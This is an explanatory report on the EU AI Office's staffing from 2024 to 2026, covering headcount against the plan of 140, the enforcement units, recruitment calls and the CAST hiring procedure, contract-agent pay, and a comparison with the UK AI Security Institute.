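# Staffing the EU AI Office: recruitment, headcount and technical expertise

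## What is the AI Office, and how does its staff compare with the plan?

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency, and enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models can perform many different tasks and are built into many products. Examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The rules are part of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?*, the Commission set up the Office by a decision of January 2024 as one of several directorates in DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy. The Office began as a reorganisation of the Commission's existing AI staff. In May 2024 the Commission named Lucilla Sioli as its head. She was already running the directorate for AI and digital industry.

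The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Four units promote AI and have no part in policing it. Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research. AI Innovation and Policy Coordination oversees the EU's AI strategy and encourages businesses to adopt the technology. AI for Societal Good works with international partners on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to the launch text that EUbusiness carried in May 2024. AI in Health and Life Science joined the original five units within the Office's first year.

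The remaining two units handle enforcement. *European Union launches new AI Office*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes how the Regulation and Compliance unit (A.2 in the Commission's numbering) works with member states so that they apply the Act in the same way, and contributes to investigations and sanctions. The AI Safety unit (A.3) evaluates GPAI models and their systemic risks, which is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for instance through cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

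GPAI providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The Office could deal with them only informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them, so it needed its staff by then. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, through a programming interface or the source code, if the documents are not enough or its scientific advisers raise an alert. Article 93 allows it to require changes and, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 covers fines.

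The maximum fine for a GPAI provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Some articles, including Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, give 7% instead. That higher maximum, with a fixed amount of €35 million, applies to the AI practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as harmful manipulation. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), from the Cypriot newspaper Politis, sets out both levels. The Office has enforced those prohibitions for some AI systems since August 2026, so the 7% maximum is relevant to its work, though not to breaches of the GPAI rules.

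### The plan for 140 and the counts since

The staffing plan dates from the political deal on the AI Act in December 2023. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who had negotiated the Act for his political group as a shadow rapporteur, recalled in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that the deal came with a promise of 80 additional staff to implement the Act. Five months after the deal, the Commission announced the structure of the Office. Euronews reported on 29 May 2024 that the Office would employ 140 people, some 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit (Kroet, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*). About 60 were therefore already in place.

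The 80 posts promised in 2023 appear to be the same 80 planned in May 2024, but their purpose had widened. According to Voss, the promise was for staff to implement the AI Act. The May 2024 plan covered an Office of five units, most of which do other work. Voss complained in December 2024 that the new staff seemed to be spread across the whole Office, including its international work and AI for societal good, which he thought deserved their own resources.

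The launch text has since caused some confusion. The version EUbusiness carried described the Office as "employing more than 140 staff", although well under half that number were in place at the time. In documents from 2024, that figure is the planned headcount.

Counts of actual staff came later, from several sources. Voss reported that the Office had around 85 people in December 2024, only around 30 of whom worked specifically on the AI Act. In May 2025, Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* reported 100 full-time positions and a plan to reach 140 by the end of that year. *European AI Office*, a page on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, reported more than 100 experts at about the same time, one year after the launch. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported more than 125 people in autumn 2025, with another 35 recruits planned by the end of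 the year.

The next figure came from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. After revelations about Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked her how many officials worked on advanced models. She replied in writing that the Office employs more than 140 people, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The report was online by 9 June 2026.

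| Date | Number | What it counts | Plan or actual | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 80 | Extra staff to implement the AI Act | Promise | Voss |
| 29 May 2024 | 140, about 80 still to recruit | Whole Office | Plan | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office | Actual | Voss |
| December 2024 | About 30 | Staff working specifically on the AI Act | Actual | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | Full-time positions, whole Office | Actual | Kroet |
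| May 2025 | 140 by the end of 2025 | Full-time positions, whole Office | Plan | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Actual | Transformer |
| Autumn 2025 | 35 more by the end of 2025 | New recruits, whole Office | Plan | Transformer |
| By 9 June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office | Actual | Pisonero Hernández |

The available counts do not show whether the Office reached 140 staff by the end of 2025. Between May and autumn 2025 it grew by roughly five people a month, and at that rate it would have reached 140 around the turn of the year. But the Commission's web page still listed "more than 125 staff" in a version that mentions a political agreement of 7 May 2026. Either nobody had updated the number for half a year, or growth had slowed sharply. The record shows only that the Office passed 140 at some point between autumn 2025 and early June 2026. It was therefore at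 most about five months late, and it reached 140 before the enforcement powers began.

The 35 recruits that Transformer reported would have brought the Office from 125 staff to about 160 by the end of 2025, a total Transformer itself gave. The Office seems to have fallen short of that, since Virkkunen put its staff at "more than 140" half a year later. Some of the 35 may have been meant to replace people who were leaving. During 2025, at least two staff members moved to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

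### How many of the 140 enforce the Act

The Office's total of 140 staff includes people who fund robotics research and others who run international projects on cancer diagnosis. For the supervision of AI developers, the relevant number is the staff of A.2 and A.3. Politis, citing the Cyprus News Agency, put that number at 71, about half of the Office, on 1 August 2026, the day before the powers took effect.

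If Voss's figure of 30 covered the same two units, enforcement staff more than doubled in twenty months, while the Office as a whole grew by about two thirds. Voss did not define the group, but A.2 and A.3 are the units he wanted to see grow. On those numbers, about 40 of the Office's net gain of roughly 55 staff were in the units that enforce the Act. The Commission appears to have corrected much of the imbalance that Voss described.

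However, it had not clearly kept the 2023 promise of 80 *additional* people for the AI Act. That would mean more than 80 in total, and the two units together had 71, including those who were there at the start. Other parts of the Office also do some AI Act work. The innovation unit, for example, supports regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can try out AI systems before selling them. Counting that work would narrow the gap, but no public figure shows by how much.

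Estimates of the size of the AI Safety unit alone differ slightly. Virkkunen's answer put it at "over 40" staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web on 28 July, put it at 36. The New York Times reported about 40 staff on 27 September 2026, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

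A unit that was recruiting is unlikely to have shrunk from over 40 to 36 and then recovered within four months, so the figures were probably counted differently. A Commission unit can contain permanent officials, contract agents on fixed terms, experts on loan from national administrations, agency staff and trainees, and a count may include all of these or only some. It may also cover posts instead of people, or include recruits who have accepted an offer but not yet arrived. Ordinary departures could explain a small part of the difference. None of the three figures came with a definition. The gap is only about five people. Since the two units have 71 staff together, A.2 has between 30 and 35 and A.3 has between 36 and the low forties.

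The headline on Stan's article is a little misleading because it gives the unit "wielding" the new powers as 36 people, when the lawyers and policy staff of A.2 also work on investigations and sanctions. For enforcement as a whole, 71 is the fairer number. The figure of 36 counts only the Commission staff whose job is to test frontier models or judge developers' own tests.

The AI Office also gets help from advisers and neighbouring services that are not included in the 140. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, which can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations under Article 92. Virkkunen also named ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports DG CONNECT and its separate cybersecurity unit. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos.

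### The omnibus posts and the 38 additional people

The plan for 140 staff was made before the Office had its present job. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a law known as the AI omnibus. The law moved work from national authorities to Brussels, though most of the public argument was about its delay to the rules on high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the enforcement powers began.

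This work is the supervision of AI *systems*, the finished products in which models run. The original Act already let the Office supervise a system built on a GPAI model when the same provider had developed both, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the omnibus made this responsibility exclusive and extended it to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, and to AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in products that have their own safety legislation, and systems for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. The Office also gained new tools: on-site inspections, binding commitments from companies, and periodic penalty payments alongside fines.

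The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates that this extra work needs 53 full-time equivalents (FTE, a unit in which two half-time employees count as one), and that internal redeployment can cover 15 of them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported the number for the news service MLex on 6 November 2025, two weeks before the proposal confirmed it. Not all of the 53 are for enforcement, because the new tasks include an EU-level regulatory sandbox, planned from 2028. The Commission added that the cost should be set against savings in the member states, whose authorities no longer have to oversee the systems in question.

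Subtracting 15 from 53 leaves 38 posts that the Commission could not fill by redeployment. Eight months later, an Associated Press story of 31 July 2026, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), reported that the Office was "now expanding" and that 38 more people would start to monitor AI companies. The story did not connect them with the omnibus, but these are almost certainly the same posts, because the number matches exactly and the omnibus had entered into force that week.

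The 38 very probably had not started work yet, although the wording could suggest that a new team had just arrived. If they had joined A.2 and A.3 in June or July and were included in the 71 counted on 1 August, the two units would have had only 33 people between them shortly before. But Virkkunen had reported more than 40 in the AI Safety unit alone by early June. If they had arrived after 1 August, the AI Safety unit should have grown noticeably by late September, unless nearly all of them went to A.2, but the New York Times still found about 40 people there.

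Politis gives the more plausible account. It reported that the Commission had advertised contract positions in the two units and expected about 40 additional posts to become available across both during 2027. "About 40" may be 38 rounded up. If so, the 53 posts in the omnibus proposal, the 38 people in the Associated Press story and the 40 or so posts for 2027 describe one expansion at three stages, and adding them together would count the same people up to three times. The Commission has not publicly linked the figures, so the overlap remains an inference, and some of the posts for 2027 may have another source of funding.

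Official documents from the start of enforcement do not resolve the point. The European Commission's press release from the end of July, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), contains no staff figure. It mentions the Scientific Panel and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and it says that member states' own authorities need adequate resources. The European Parliament's summary of the adopted omnibus, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), says that the Commission must give the Office adequate human, financial and technical resources, but gives no figures.

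As of late November 2026, Virkkunen's total was still the most recent one published. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Going by the published counts, the Office staff doing this work were the 71 counted in the summer. If the Commission fills all the posts it expects in 2027 and nobody leaves, A.2 and A.3 will have about 110 people at the end of that year. If these are the omnibus posts, the increase is meant for work that the omnibus added after the Commission had set the target of 140.

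## How does the Office hire, and what does it offer?

The Commission expects roughly 40 posts for 2027, all for contract agents. Unlike permanent officials, contract agents are not counted in the official list of posts attached to the EU budget. The AI Office has held four main recruitment rounds since March 2024, three for contract agents and one, in mid-2024, for experts on loan from national administrations.

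| Round | Profiles | Posts | Type of contract | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Technology specialists, administrative assistants | Not stated | Contract agents (FG IV and FG III) | 27 March 2024 | Probably at least 21 of the 27 technology specialists recruited |
| May 2024 | Technology specialists, legal officers, policy specialists | 20 (6, 7 and 7) | Seconded national experts | 25 July 2024 | Probably up to 6 of the same 27; no figure for the rest |
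| December 2024 | Legal officers, policy officers | Not stated | Contract agents (FG IV) | 15 January 2025 | No published figure |
| July 2026 | Technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists, paralegals | About 40 | Contract agents (FG IV; paralegals FG III) | 8 September 2026 | No hires announced by early December 2026 |

### The rounds of 2024

The Commission opened its first two calls on 7 March 2024 and gave candidates less than three weeks to apply, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). It sought technology specialists in Function Group IV (FG IV), the highest of the four categories of contract agent, and administrative assistants in Function Group III (FG III). It planned to hold interviews in late spring and have the first recruits start in autumn, but did not say how many people it wanted. The University of Groningen's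 *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024) reprints the notice.

For the second round, Charalambous (2024), a head of unit in the Commission's human resources department, wrote to member states on 14 May 2024 to ask for help finding 20 seconded national experts. A seconded expert normally stays on the home employer's payroll, and the Commission adds allowances. The Commission accepted applications only through the permanent representations, the member states' missions to the EU. Secondments were for one year, extendable up to four. For the policy specialists, the European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) gave the third quarter of 2024 as the provisional start, which left little more than two months after the deadline.

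The only published hiring result is for technical staff. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the Commission had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, in March and July 2024. The March round is clearly the first contract-agent call. The July round is harder to identify, because the Commission does not seem to have opened a call for technology specialists that month. *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024), the Commission's announcement of its December calls, mentions no earlier calls except those of March.

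However, July was the deadline for seconded experts, so Transformer's second round is probably the secondment call. If the Commission kept to its plan of six technology posts in that call, at least 21 of the 27 came from the March call. Not all 27 arrived in 2024, since on 12 December the Commission described the March calls as "currently undergoing recruitment". The 27 do not include lawyers, policy specialists or administrative assistants.

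The December 2024 calls were for legal and policy officers in FG IV and required at least three years' experience. Recruits could join any of the five units the Office then had. The Commission expected to interview candidates in early 2025 and have recruits start from that spring. It again did not say how many posts were available. Voss complained about this in the European Business Review a week later, and the Commission has not published a result since.

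The Office also advertises single posts between the main rounds. In May 2025 the European Commission (2025) sought a team leader for legal and policy work on technical requirements and standards. The post was apparently for a temporary agent, a separate category of fixed-term staff. In summer 2026 the A.2 unit advertised for one legal officer, with a deadline of 17 August (European Commission, *Make a difference*, 2026).

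### The 2026 call

The latest round is the first in which the Commission has told contract-agent candidates roughly how many posts there are. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) gives DG CONNECT's estimate of about 40 openings during 2027, all to enforce the AI Act and mainly in A.2 and A.3.

The technical profiles have become much more specific since 2024. In the first call, the Commission looked for research scientists, computer scientists, software and data engineers, and hardware specialists with proven experience in AI. It treated experience of testing models, red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment as a strong asset. In 2026 it divides technology specialists into ten sub-profiles:

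- AI and machine learning, including large-scale training and AI agents
- AI software engineering
- sociotechnical research, such as experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society
- AI security, including the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and AI-enabled cyberattacks
- AI safety, including model evaluations, red teaming and interpretability
- technical project management
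- audit and compliance
- particular risk areas, such as loss of control, harmful manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- AI infrastructure, including chips and their supply chain
- forecasting and quantitative analysis

Many of the skills that counted as an advantage for applicants in 2024 now have their own job descriptions. The auditor and forecaster roles are new, and they suit an Office that has to check companies' compliance and anticipate what their next models can do. Recruits in 2024 were to build evaluation tools and help draw up the codes of practice that spell out the GPAI rules, while those in 2026 may also take part in joint investigations with member states.

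The formal requirements for technical candidates seem to be lower in 2026 than in 2024. For the March 2024 call, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, listed a master's degree in a relevant field and at least one year of technical experience as essential. The 2026 profile for technology specialists has no such minimum. It is open to people who recognise themselves in one or more of the sub-profiles, or who bring "a complementary mix of technical and scientific skills". Candidates must still meet the general FG IV requirement of a university degree of at least three years.

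The Commission has relaxed its degree and experience requirements for lawyers. In December 2024, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024) required a master's degree and three years' experience in EU digital legislation. Lawyers now need two years' experience with a master's degree or three with a bachelor's, and experience in competition or product safety law also counts. But the Office, which was preparing guidelines in 2024, needs people who can run cases in 2026, and candidates must now have hands-on experience of compliance monitoring, audits or investigations, either at an authority or for supervised companies.

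The two remaining profiles support those cases. Operations specialists track contacts with AI providers, follow up on missed deadlines and prepare briefings. Paralegals manage case files and organise evidence.

### How a contract agent is hired

All the contract-agent calls use CAST, the EU's selection system for contract staff. The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which recruits for all the EU institutions, runs the CAST database.

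1. The candidate registers in the CAST database, which is always open, and chooses at least one profile in the right function group. There is no test at this stage.
2. The candidate fills in DG CONNECT's online form before the deadline of the call. This is the expression of interest. Anyone who fits several of the four profiles in the 2026 call should choose the one that interests them most.
3. The Commission stores the forms and searches them each time a post becomes vacant.
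4. The people who match the vacancy best may receive an invitation to a computer-based multiple-choice test. Nobody can start work without having passed a CAST test for the relevant function group.
5. A panel interviews the shortlisted candidates. For the legal officer post in A.2, the interview is in English and possibly a second EU language. The Commission may contact candidates for an interview before or after the test.
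6. The Commission makes an offer to the person it selects, who must produce documents to support the claims in the application and pass a medical check. Rules on conflicts of interest also apply.

An expression of interest tells DG CONNECT that someone in the CAST database would like to work for the AI Office. It is not an application for a particular post, and it may never match a vacancy. The European Commission also warns that inviting a candidate to the test or an interview does not commit it to offering a job, even if the candidate passes the test. Many people will hear nothing back; for the A.2 legal officer post, for example, the Commission contacts only those it has chosen to interview.

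Applying for that post is more like applying for an ordinary job, because candidates send a CV and a form to the unit for one described role. They must still be in the CAST database.

### Eligibility and contract terms

Applicants must be citizens of an EU member state. They need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. The notice for the A.2 legal officer defines these as C1 (advanced) and B2 (upper-intermediate) on the common European scale. Applicants must also have met any military service obligations and provide character references.

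The Commission does not reserve posts for particular nationalities, but in the same notice it strongly encourages applications from nationals of 14 member states under-represented among its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden.

The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a total of six years. A technology specialist who started in autumn 2024 will therefore have to leave or find another type of post by autumn 2030. Recruits in FG IV spend their first nine months on probation. The 2026 jobs are all in Brussels, whereas the December 2024 call for legal officers also listed Luxembourg.

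The 2026 call makes recruitment conditional on the EU budget for 2027 and the long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, which earlier calls did not emphasise. The Commission reserves the right to postpone, reduce or stop recruitment. The long-term budget matters because a one-year contract that starts during 2027 will run into 2028.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on the EU's 2027 budget on 11 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). Parliament then adopted the budget by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions, as The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reported on 25 November. The budget allows €199.7 billion in commitments, which are legal pledges to fund projects. Parliament's negotiators won €300 million more than the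 Commission had proposed, for areas such as research, transport and border management.

These totals do not show whether the AI Office will get its 40 posts, and neither would the budget's list of posts, which leaves out contract agents. The remaining evidence would be a Commission decision on how to share out staff and money, but the Commission has not announced one for this call. As of early December 2026, there was also no public sign that it had begun to hire from the call.

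### Grades and pay

Contract agents' pay follows a fixed scale. The latest version is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025), published on 11 December 2025 and backdated to 1 July. Any 2026 update would probably be backdated too. FG IV has six grades, each with seven steps.

| FG IV grade | Basic monthly pay, first step | Basic monthly pay, last step | Experience for entry at this grade |
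|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | €4,449 | €5,034 | Less than 5 years |
| 14 | €5,034 | €5,696 | 5 to 17 years |
| 15 | €5,696 | €6,445 | Not an entry grade |
| 16 | €6,445 | €7,292 | 17 years or more |
| 17 | €7,292 | €8,250 | Not an entry grade |
| 18 | €8,250 | €9,335 | Not an entry grade |

The experience thresholds come from another EU body, the European Defence Agency (*Remuneration*, 2025). The Commission has its own decision on grading, but the pay examples that artificialintelligenceact.eu gave for the March 2024 call also change at five years, so the Commission probably uses the same thresholds, at least for the lower grades. Only experience beyond the minimum required for eligibility counts. Paralegals in FG III would start on €3,476 to €4,449, depending on experience.

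Staff who move to Belgium for the job usually receive an expatriation allowance, which the EU Jobs Aggregator's *How EU Salaries Work* gives as 16% of basic pay. Other allowances are available for a household and for children. Staff pay EU tax on their salary instead of national income tax.

For example, a single specialist with two years' experience who moves to Brussels from another member state would start at grade 13, on basic pay of €4,449.31 a month. The expatriation allowance would be 16% of basic pay, or €711.89, but the official minimum is €714.89, so the specialist receives that. Pay before deductions is €5,164.20. Pension, health and accident contributions take an estimated 14% of basic pay, or about €620, and EU tax takes an estimated 6%, or about €270. This leaves about €4,270 a month.

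The result is plausible compared with the 2024 examples from artificialintelligenceact.eu. On the lower pay scale of that time, a newcomer to Belgium with two years' experience, living with someone but without children, would have taken home about €4,180 a month. With more than five years' experience, they would have taken home about €4,670. Two children under six would have added €1,500 after tax, bringing the total to about €6,170. On the current scale, starting at grade 16, which requires 17 years' experience, rather than grade 14 adds about €1,410 a month before tax.

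The lead scientific adviser is paid on the much higher scale for administrators. The post appears to be at grade AD13, the lower of the two grades for Commission advisers. Basic pay at AD13 runs from €16,523 to €18,695 a month, and the lowest step is 3.7 times the starting salary of a junior technology specialist.

Transformer reported in 2025 that recent postings at the Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. Basic pay in the current FG IV entry grades is about $63,000 to $91,000 at the exchange rate used in the article, about $1.18 to the euro. The bottom of Transformer's range is a little below what a technology specialist would now earn, perhaps because it reflects an older pay table or includes FG III posts. The top is well above the basic pay of any new contract agent, although a very experienced recruit with expatriation and child allowances could reach it. For most technology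 specialists, the lower half of the range is the better guide to basic pay.

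## Why has it been hard to attract technical specialists?

The usual explanations are low pay, slow procedures, nationality restrictions and a shortage of European specialists. Most of the evidence comes from people Transformer interviewed in autumn 2025. Official documents confirm most of the rules these people complained about, but don't show how many candidates the rules put off. There appear to be no public figures on refused offers or abandoned applications.

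### Pay

A technology specialist who joins the Office as a contract agent starts on basic pay of about €53,000 to €77,000 a year, depending on experience. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer, and a few packages are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $1 million is about eleven times the top of the Office's range. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who has played a key role in Parliament's work on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can command.

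András Baneth, a public affairs consultant who specialises in EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave little room to attract people from the private sector. The official scale supports his view because it ties a recruit's grade to years of experience, so the Commission can do little to match a researcher's better offer from elsewhere.

The pay gap is clear, but its effect on hiring is less certain. Companies offer seven-figure packages to the people they want most, and the Office's candidates may have had lower-paid alternatives. Some specialists also accept lower pay to do public work. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who leads a red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

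### Procedure

Hiring at the Commission can be slow. The Commission was still recruiting from its first call nine months after opening it, and the 2026 call is for jobs that become available during 2027.

Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. This is plausible, since people with these skills have other options, but it is one person's account and the article includes no numbers. The Future of Life Institute also wants a stronger Office and, as the article disclosed, is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

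The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks at least as much of its candidates as the AI Office does. In August 2026, its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* post required a written application, a take-home test and four interviews, followed by security clearance. But AISI candidates apply for a specific job and the institute reviews applications as they arrive, whereas AI Office candidates have to wait for a vacancy.

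### Nationality and the pool of specialists

The 2026 call is open only to EU citizens, which excludes people like Davies and, since Brexit, British specialists who don't also hold EU citizenship. Kroet reported that, according to a 2023 Commission statement, EU rules allow EU institutions to employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions. Transformer therefore slightly overstated the rule when it described citizenship as a requirement for everyone at the Commission.

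The evidence for pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities is much weaker. Transformer reported that this pressure had slowed hiring and reduced the choice of candidates. Baneth doubted that there was a fixed requirement and thought it more likely that there was an "implicit political desire" for diverse perspectives. The Commission reserves no posts by nationality, and no technical candidate is known to have missed out on a job at the Office for this reason.

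Siddhi Pal, a senior policy researcher at the think tank interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality was "very small". She said many of those in demand move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam instead of Brussels. Pal gave no figures in the article. If she is right, the citizenship rule hurts recruitment more than it would in a field with many European candidates, and a larger recruitment budget would not fully solve the problem.

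### The two senior vacancies

When the Office's first structure took effect in June 2024, two senior posts, head of the AI Safety unit and lead scientific adviser, were empty. An internal source expected no announcement before the summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Commission had already chosen the heads of the other four units. One of them, Kilian Gross, had coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT before taking over the regulatory unit.

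Table.Media (2024), citing the news service Contexte, reported on 13 June that Dragoș Tudorache would run the AI Safety unit. Tudorache was one of the two MEPs who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, and he had argued strongly for a European AI office or agency. He did not get the job, for reasons that remain unclear, and the post stayed vacant for eighteen months. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 19 December that the post had gone to Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy.

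This vacancy is weak evidence of a shortage of AI researchers. The press first linked the post to a politician, and the Commission eventually gave it to a policy specialist. A slow or contested decision inside the Commission is a more likely explanation than a lack of scientists willing to work for Commission pay.

The search for a lead scientific adviser is more relevant, because that post did require a scientist. The adviser leads the Office's scientific work on GPAI models, especially testing and evaluation. The Commission first looked for one among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*.

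Petropoulos and Reddel, two researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, criticised that choice in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* when the Office was a little over 100 days old. They argued that the EU institutions were highly unlikely to already employ a suitable scientist, and pointed out that the British and American safety institutes had hired former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers early on. They also expected the choice of adviser to affect later recruitment, because other scientists would be reluctant to join an Office without a well-qualified leader.

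The Commission advertised the AI Office's adviser post in November and December 2024 and received "dozens of applications", an official told Kroet. The Commission said it would prefer a candidate from a European country. In 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief economist for competition, a post with a say in penalties for large technology companies. She withdrew after a political backlash in which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, criticised the choice of a non-EU candidate. Appointing an American as adviser could have provoked the same objection, because the adviser would help to assess models from American companies. Kroet described the Scott Morton affair alongside the Commission's preference but quoted no official who linked the two.

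By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Advisor, about nineteen months after applications closed and just over two years after the post first stood empty. Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford. He works on checking and controlling systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous systems and AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He also fitted the preference for a European. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists him as representing Italy on the Office's Scientific Panel.

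Pay probably explains less of this delay than it does for junior posts. The adviser appears to earn at least €198,000 a year, and dozens of people applied, though the number who were qualified is not public. The internal search and the long selection clearly added to the delay, and a shortage of suitable Europeans may have too.

### The specialists who did join

The Office hired technical staff throughout this period, including most or all of the 27 technology specialists from the 2024 calls. Transformer named three people who had joined the AI Safety unit by autumn 2025:

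- Jan Brauner, the unit's first staff member, came from the University of Oxford and RAND, an American research organisation.
- Simon Möller came from Google.
- Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI.

Brauner, Grosse-Holz and Abate all came from British institutions, which fits Pal's point that European specialists tend to work outside Brussels. Their recruitment also shows that some of these specialists will take a job at the Office. Others have joined on secondment. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* describes Luca Massarelli as a technology specialist and seconded national expert who worked in academic research and national cyber defence.

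It is unclear whether the three named recruits still work at the Office. The latest evidence that Brauner and Möller do is Transformer's article. CPDP's conference biography *Friederike Grosse-Holz* describes her as "Lead of AI Safety" at the Office, but it is undated and was online by November 2025. The Office has certainly lost some staff, including at least two who went to AISI in 2025. In December 2025, Bertuzzi reported a recent departure that would lead to further changes among the Office's leaders.

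### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits from the same small field and has built a larger technical team than the AI Office. The table combines Transformer's figures for 2025 with newer ones from AISI's website and job notice. The last row draws on *Looking Ahead*, a 2025 policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues that compares the functions of the two bodies.

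| | AI Office | AISI | Source for AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | More than 140 (June 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | Transformer |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so people in the AI Safety unit (June 2026) | About 90 (August 2025); more than 100 (October 2026) | Transformer; AI Security Institute |
| Funding | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) | £100 million at the start; £66 million a year (June 2026) | Transformer; AI Security Institute |
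| Pay for new specialists | About €53,000 to €77,000 basic | £65,000 to £145,000, or about €74,000 to €166,000 (August 2026) | AI Security Institute |
| Nationality | EU citizens | Any nationality possible, subject to security checks | AI Security Institute |
| Investigates breaches of AI law | Yes | No | Thurnherr and colleagues |

AISI has at least twice as many technical staff as the AI Safety unit. AISI's latest published total headcount is more than a year old, so the difference in overall size may have changed. Its technical team seems to have grown only modestly since August 2025, although "more than 100" may be a round number that nobody has updated. The British AI minister used almost the same figure in a speech on 12 October 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

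AISI can pay more because it adds a technical allowance to the basic salary. At the highest level, the allowance makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 total. The post advertised in August 2026 was outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff because it required expertise in frontier AI.

The difference is smaller for junior staff once tax is included. By a rough calculation, a £65,000 salary leaves about £47,000 (about €54,000) a year after tax, national insurance and pension contributions. A junior specialist who moves to Brussels for the AI Office keeps about €51,000, because EU tax is low and the Office pays an expatriation allowance. The gap is wide for senior specialists. AISI's top salary leaves about €98,000 after deductions, more than a new contract agent at the Office's highest entry grade earns before deductions, even with the expatriation allowance.

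Even so, AISI's top salary is about $196,000, far below the packages at leading AI companies. A public body can still build a strong technical team while paying less than companies do. AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. Irving is its chief scientist, and Leung became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

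The institute's wider choice of nationalities probably helps it recruit. It encourages people to apply even if they do not meet the civil service's standard nationality rules, but the post advertised in August 2026 required a security clearance for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years.

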